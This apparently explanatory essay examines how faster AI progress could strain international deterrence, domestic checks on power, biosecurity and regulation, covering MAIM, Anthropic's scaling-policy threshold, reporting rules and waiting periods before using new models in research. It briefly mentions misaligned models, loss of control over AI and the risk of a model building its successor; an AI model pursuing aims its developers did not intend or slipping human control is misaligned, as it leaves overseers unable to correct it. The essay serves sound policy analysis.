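The country leading in AI would find it very hard to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, according to the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The leader would have to destroy or disable nearly every weapon at the first attempt, without being able to test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could respond to each new threat much more cheaply, by disconnecting its nuclear command system from outside networks, adding decoys or choosing its own moves at random. Even if the leader built a perfect missile shield, the defender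 could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon concludes that being first to AGI is unlikely to bring the sudden military advantage that would justify panic. The argument is strongest for countries that already have well-protected nuclear forces. It offers little reassurance to the many countries without such forces. Fearon also accepts that nuclear powers might need a costly and dangerous arms race to keep their protection.

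A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could secure scarce minerals, sites for power stations or resources in space before others recognised their value. This would require a lot of construction, so rivals would have longer to object than in a cyberattack.

### Acting before a rival gets too far ahead

Leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack to prevent a decisive lead that was never possible. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of a preventive attack is highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and rapid change, and to give a lasting advantage to whoever develops it first. The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI could become help them prepare, but might also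 make them more willing to attack.

How much time governments think they have also affects their decisions. In RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice depended on how long they thought the United States had to act. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

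The best-known plan for managing this danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. It would start with a cyberattack and, if that failed, strike the rival's data centres. Each side would know this and so hold back from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will probably be inclined to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that the right precautions could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

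The main objection is that each country has to know how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress and attack a data centre that was only running consumer products.

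Acceleration leaves rivals less time to respond to a dangerous project. Suppose that, at today's pace, sabotage can still stop a project for a year after the first signs of danger appear. A rival that needs two months to notice the signs, check them and decide has ten months left to act. At ten times the pace, the window lasts about five weeks, and a rival that still needs two months misses it. A government that expects to miss the window has a reason to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, and the other side has a reason to attack before that.

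Sabotage would also do more damage if progress were ten times faster, since a one-month delay would set the victim back by ten months of progress at today's pace. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would slow AI development without stopping it for good. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The paper also argues that if countries protected their AI projects well against cyberattacks, only missiles would remain as a threat, which would make deterrence through threats of sabotage dangerously unstable. Such deterrence also requires some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time, a requirement that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examines.

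Some analysts doubt that the situation will be this tense. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims about how military AI will transform deterrence. Others accept the danger but reject threats as a solution. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the United States better able to withstand whatever a rival develops. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack, although this protection may take years to build.

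Faster progress might even help by shortening a dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. If that period contains two years' worth of progress, it would last about ten weeks at ten times the pace. Miles Brundage, another contributor, in effect argues that racing through it would push companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

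Their disagreement depends partly on what causes wars in such a period. If each week of uncertainty carries a fixed risk, a shorter period is safer. But if the risk comes from surprises, a tenfold speedup means the same number occur in ten weeks, with less time to recover from each. The critics of MAIM seem to expect a crisis to start in a way closer to the second, in which case speed would make the period more dangerous.

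### Checks on power inside a country

Courts, legislatures and rival agencies can't restrain a government that can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. Chan and colleagues worry that a small group with secret access to the best AI could do that, for instance by using it to persuade key officials. If AI also took over the work of officials and soldiers, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

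The cooperation of soldiers and police can matter within hours. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it. The country's Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which an automated force that obeyed only the president would not have done.

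MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on supporters who could abandon them, and that an automated army and police force would remove this weakness. They also consider whether a company could build such a force from scratch if factories became productive enough. These dangers could arise without fast progress, but faster progress would give legislators less time to pass laws about automated forces before someone had one.

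The spread of capable AI could preserve some of these checks. If opposition parties, courts and journalists had systems nearly as good as the government's, they could uncover a plot or answer propaganda. That protection would weaken if progress sped up so much that being four months behind the government meant missing what used to be three years of progress. It would also do little against physical force, because having excellent AI wouldn't give a legislature control of an army.

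Spreading AI widely also carries risks. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from small groups and individuals who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to run campaigns that destroy trust in government. Limiting the best AI to a few actors reduces this danger but makes it easier for them to abuse it. Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, but expects this to be extremely difficult because the same AI has many legitimate uses.

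### Why the order of inventions matters

AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person separately.

Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every five days. After 60 days, about the time Amodei thinks a vaccine needs to win approval, about 400,000 people would be infected. Skipping the two days Moderna spent designing its COVID-19 vaccine would mean about a quarter fewer infections by the time the new vaccine was ready. That would help, but much less than faster trials and production would. Distribution takes even longer. More than two years after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, about three in ten people worldwide had not had a dose.

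Some defences work against almost any virus, so people can prepare them before knowing which one is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new diseases early, and a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. Whether these are ready in time depends on the pace of AI. Suppose they take three years to put in place, and AI that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus is five years away at today's pace. The defences are then ready two years early. If AI progress suddenly becomes ten times faster but the defences still take three years, that AI arrives in six months, and people are exposed for two and a half years.

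Computer security is more balanced, because AI can speed up both attack and defence, writing repairs as fast as it finds flaws. But a repair protects only the computers that receive it. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world that hadn't received the fix, including many in British hospitals. If AI finds flaws much faster than hospitals install updates, attackers benefit even when repairs exist. Automatic updates would remove much of that advantage.

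Some defensive inventions could make war more likely. A country with an effective missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Its rivals, expecting this, might strike before the shield was finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count missile defence among the inventions that could lead to war. But better ways to verify arms agreements could make rivals safer if these were developed before the weapons.

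### When politics really fell behind

In the early nuclear years, the United States and the Soviet Union had time to agree on controlling atomic weapons but didn't trust each other enough. That makes the period a poor example of technology outrunning politics, although it is the usual one. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. In June 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. It would give up its own bombs only once inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. The talks had deadlocked by May 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet test.

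The same years are also evidence against the idea that a lead must become decisive. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although some Americans argued that it should. But this is only one case, and the country was tired of war and had only about 50 bombs in 1948.

But if weapons had advanced ten times faster while diplomacy moved at its actual speed, the Soviet test would have come about five months after the American one, in December 1945, six months before the United States made its proposal.

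Some problems have developed slowly enough for governments to respond. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Few companies made those chemicals, and no country expected to gain power over its rivals by producing more of them.

The crisis that began the First World War is a better example of events moving too fast for diplomacy. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands on 23 July 1914, and twelve days later most of Europe's great powers were at war. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's army was ready, so once Russia mobilised, German commanders thought every day of talks made the plan less likely to work. But Germany had made that plan years earlier, and historians still disagree about whether the leaders ran out of time or were willing to fight.

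A later nuclear case is closer to what acceleration might do. In November 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting their long-range missiles. The United States had already tested missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and it began deploying them in June 1970. The 1972 agreement limited the number of missiles but not how many warheads each could carry, and the American arsenal of long-range warheads more than doubled during the decade. Speed wasn't the only cause, since the United States also wanted to keep its advantage. But the negotiators had only seven months before the new missiles entered service, and they would have had three weeks if deployment had come ten times faster.

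## Thresholds, reporting and deliberate delay

Passing a law takes a long time even when no foreign rival has to agree to it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In 2025 California took almost nine months to pass a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, nine months would bring as much progress as seven and a half years at the current pace.

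Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare responses beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. That requires a threshold that people can measure while there is still time to act. Anthropic's safety rules include such a threshold, and in November 2026 the company told investors that it had reached it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous AI capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one of which was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for this level. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating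 research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Whether Anthropic has met the first condition can depend on the choice of baseline. METR estimated a doubling by comparing Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline in the policy is the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. If Anthropic's best stretch was 25% faster than its average over those months, METR's factor of 2 would fall to 1.6. AI was also helping Anthropic's engineers during 2025, so part of METR's baseline period may not count as a time before AI contributed much.

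The second condition is easier to meet because the cause only has to be plausible. A stricter rule could require AI alone to double the pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, progress from all causes would then have to be 2.25 times as fast. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the published findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

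Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

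Counting expected progress makes the threshold a better warning, because measurements lag. If a company's pace doubles on 1 July, its average for the calendar year is only 1.5 times the old pace, and a twelve-month average won't reach 2 until the following July. There was also some reason to expect further acceleration, since *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But a forecast leaves a company more room for judgement than a measurement does, and the company could use that room in its own favour.

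Crossing the threshold has smaller consequences than it might once have had. Under its original policy, Anthropic would have stopped training an AI that reached a given threshold unless it was certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

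The main duty that remains is to explain the risks. An unsigned web summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, describes the version of February 2026. Once Anthropic crossed that version's threshold for AI research, it had to publish a case identifying the risks from misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) and what it was doing about them. Anthropic had revised the policy by July, so this duty may have changed. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also covers regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

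### What companies would have to report

Anthropic chose its own threshold, collected the evidence and decided how much of it to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require the most advanced companies to report standard indicators to both governments and outside auditors.

Some indicators would help establish whether an intelligence explosion is possible. For example, economists could better estimate the returns to research effort if they knew how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Other indicators would help detect the start of an explosion, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. Anthropic already publishes a similar figure. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI reports how often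 its agents finish tasks of a given length, so a common standard would help make the companies' figures comparable.

Companies would also report incidents involving AI they use internally, and how they decide to give that AI a larger role in research. Current rules require little of this. Chan and colleagues find that the rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

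| Rules | What they require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Standard measures of how fast AI research is accelerating |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Acceleration that causes no incident |
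| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | Clear coverage of models that a company uses only internally |

California's three-month interval between summaries would also be long during an explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as today, each summary would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

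In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has already begun to allow. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of supervision to that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

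*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which a private evaluator such as METR can't do. Amodei's proposed law would partly meet this objection by letting the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. That would be hard to enforce with current measurements. In METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores, estimates of the pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Depending on the analysis, the company could be well within a limit of twice the earlier pace or far above it.

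The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check such a cap by counting chips, but a fixed cap allows more research as software improves. If the computing power AI needs to do the same research falls by two thirds each year, the cap has to fall at the same rate to keep the amount of research constant.

Chan and colleagues want governments to have emergency plans ready for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. Governments could arrange in advance with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research projects, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They could also practise with war games.

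### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

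Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

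The delay has so small an effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Researchers keep finding better methods with the help of existing models, and can use those methods when training starts in January. If software improves threefold a year, six weeks of research makes training about 14% more efficient. The main loss is that researchers get the new model's help six weeks late. As a rough check, if the new model would have made research 5% to 7% faster than the old one during those weeks, Anthropic would lose two to three days of progress out of 42.

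The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's and includes estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Wait before using a new model in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
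|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A fixed wait also matters more as progress speeds up. Researchers who use a model 14 days behind the best one miss two weeks of progress at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, they would miss as much as now happens in more than four months. The wait lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, so the loop can't keep getting shorter. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

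These estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. If the effect keeps growing as it does between their two estimates, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of stopping.

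The wait could still be useful if people used it to examine the new model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar investigation would fit into 90 days but not into 14. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the wait only when a company releases the model to the public. The reasoning, as summarised in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), is that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust the model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build the next one.

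### Objections to slowing down

Slower progress could lead to more deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI eventually prevents half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a four-month delay would mean about ten million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800. Whether it would do so depends on how people used the four months.

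A waiting period also gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a complete halt. It stops a company from using a new model to build better AI, but doctors and biologists could use the model immediately if the company released it.

Rivals might not slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's prospectus to mean that it wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic slowed down alone, though only slightly. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

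A law could bind all US companies, but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of that lead if Chinese companies kept going. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips.

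Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious about an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

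US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, so it is risky for companies to arrange a slowdown among themselves. Amodei has asked for an exemption. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, argues that an exemption would let the leading companies regulate themselves while they called for restrictions on open models. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

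But a government that can halt research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, which would then have the best AI to itself. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they block a model, so that they can't do it arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risks is so undeveloped, but would still rather give governments this power than trust companies to judge their own work. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less to decide, although someone still has to judge which models are new enough for it to apply.
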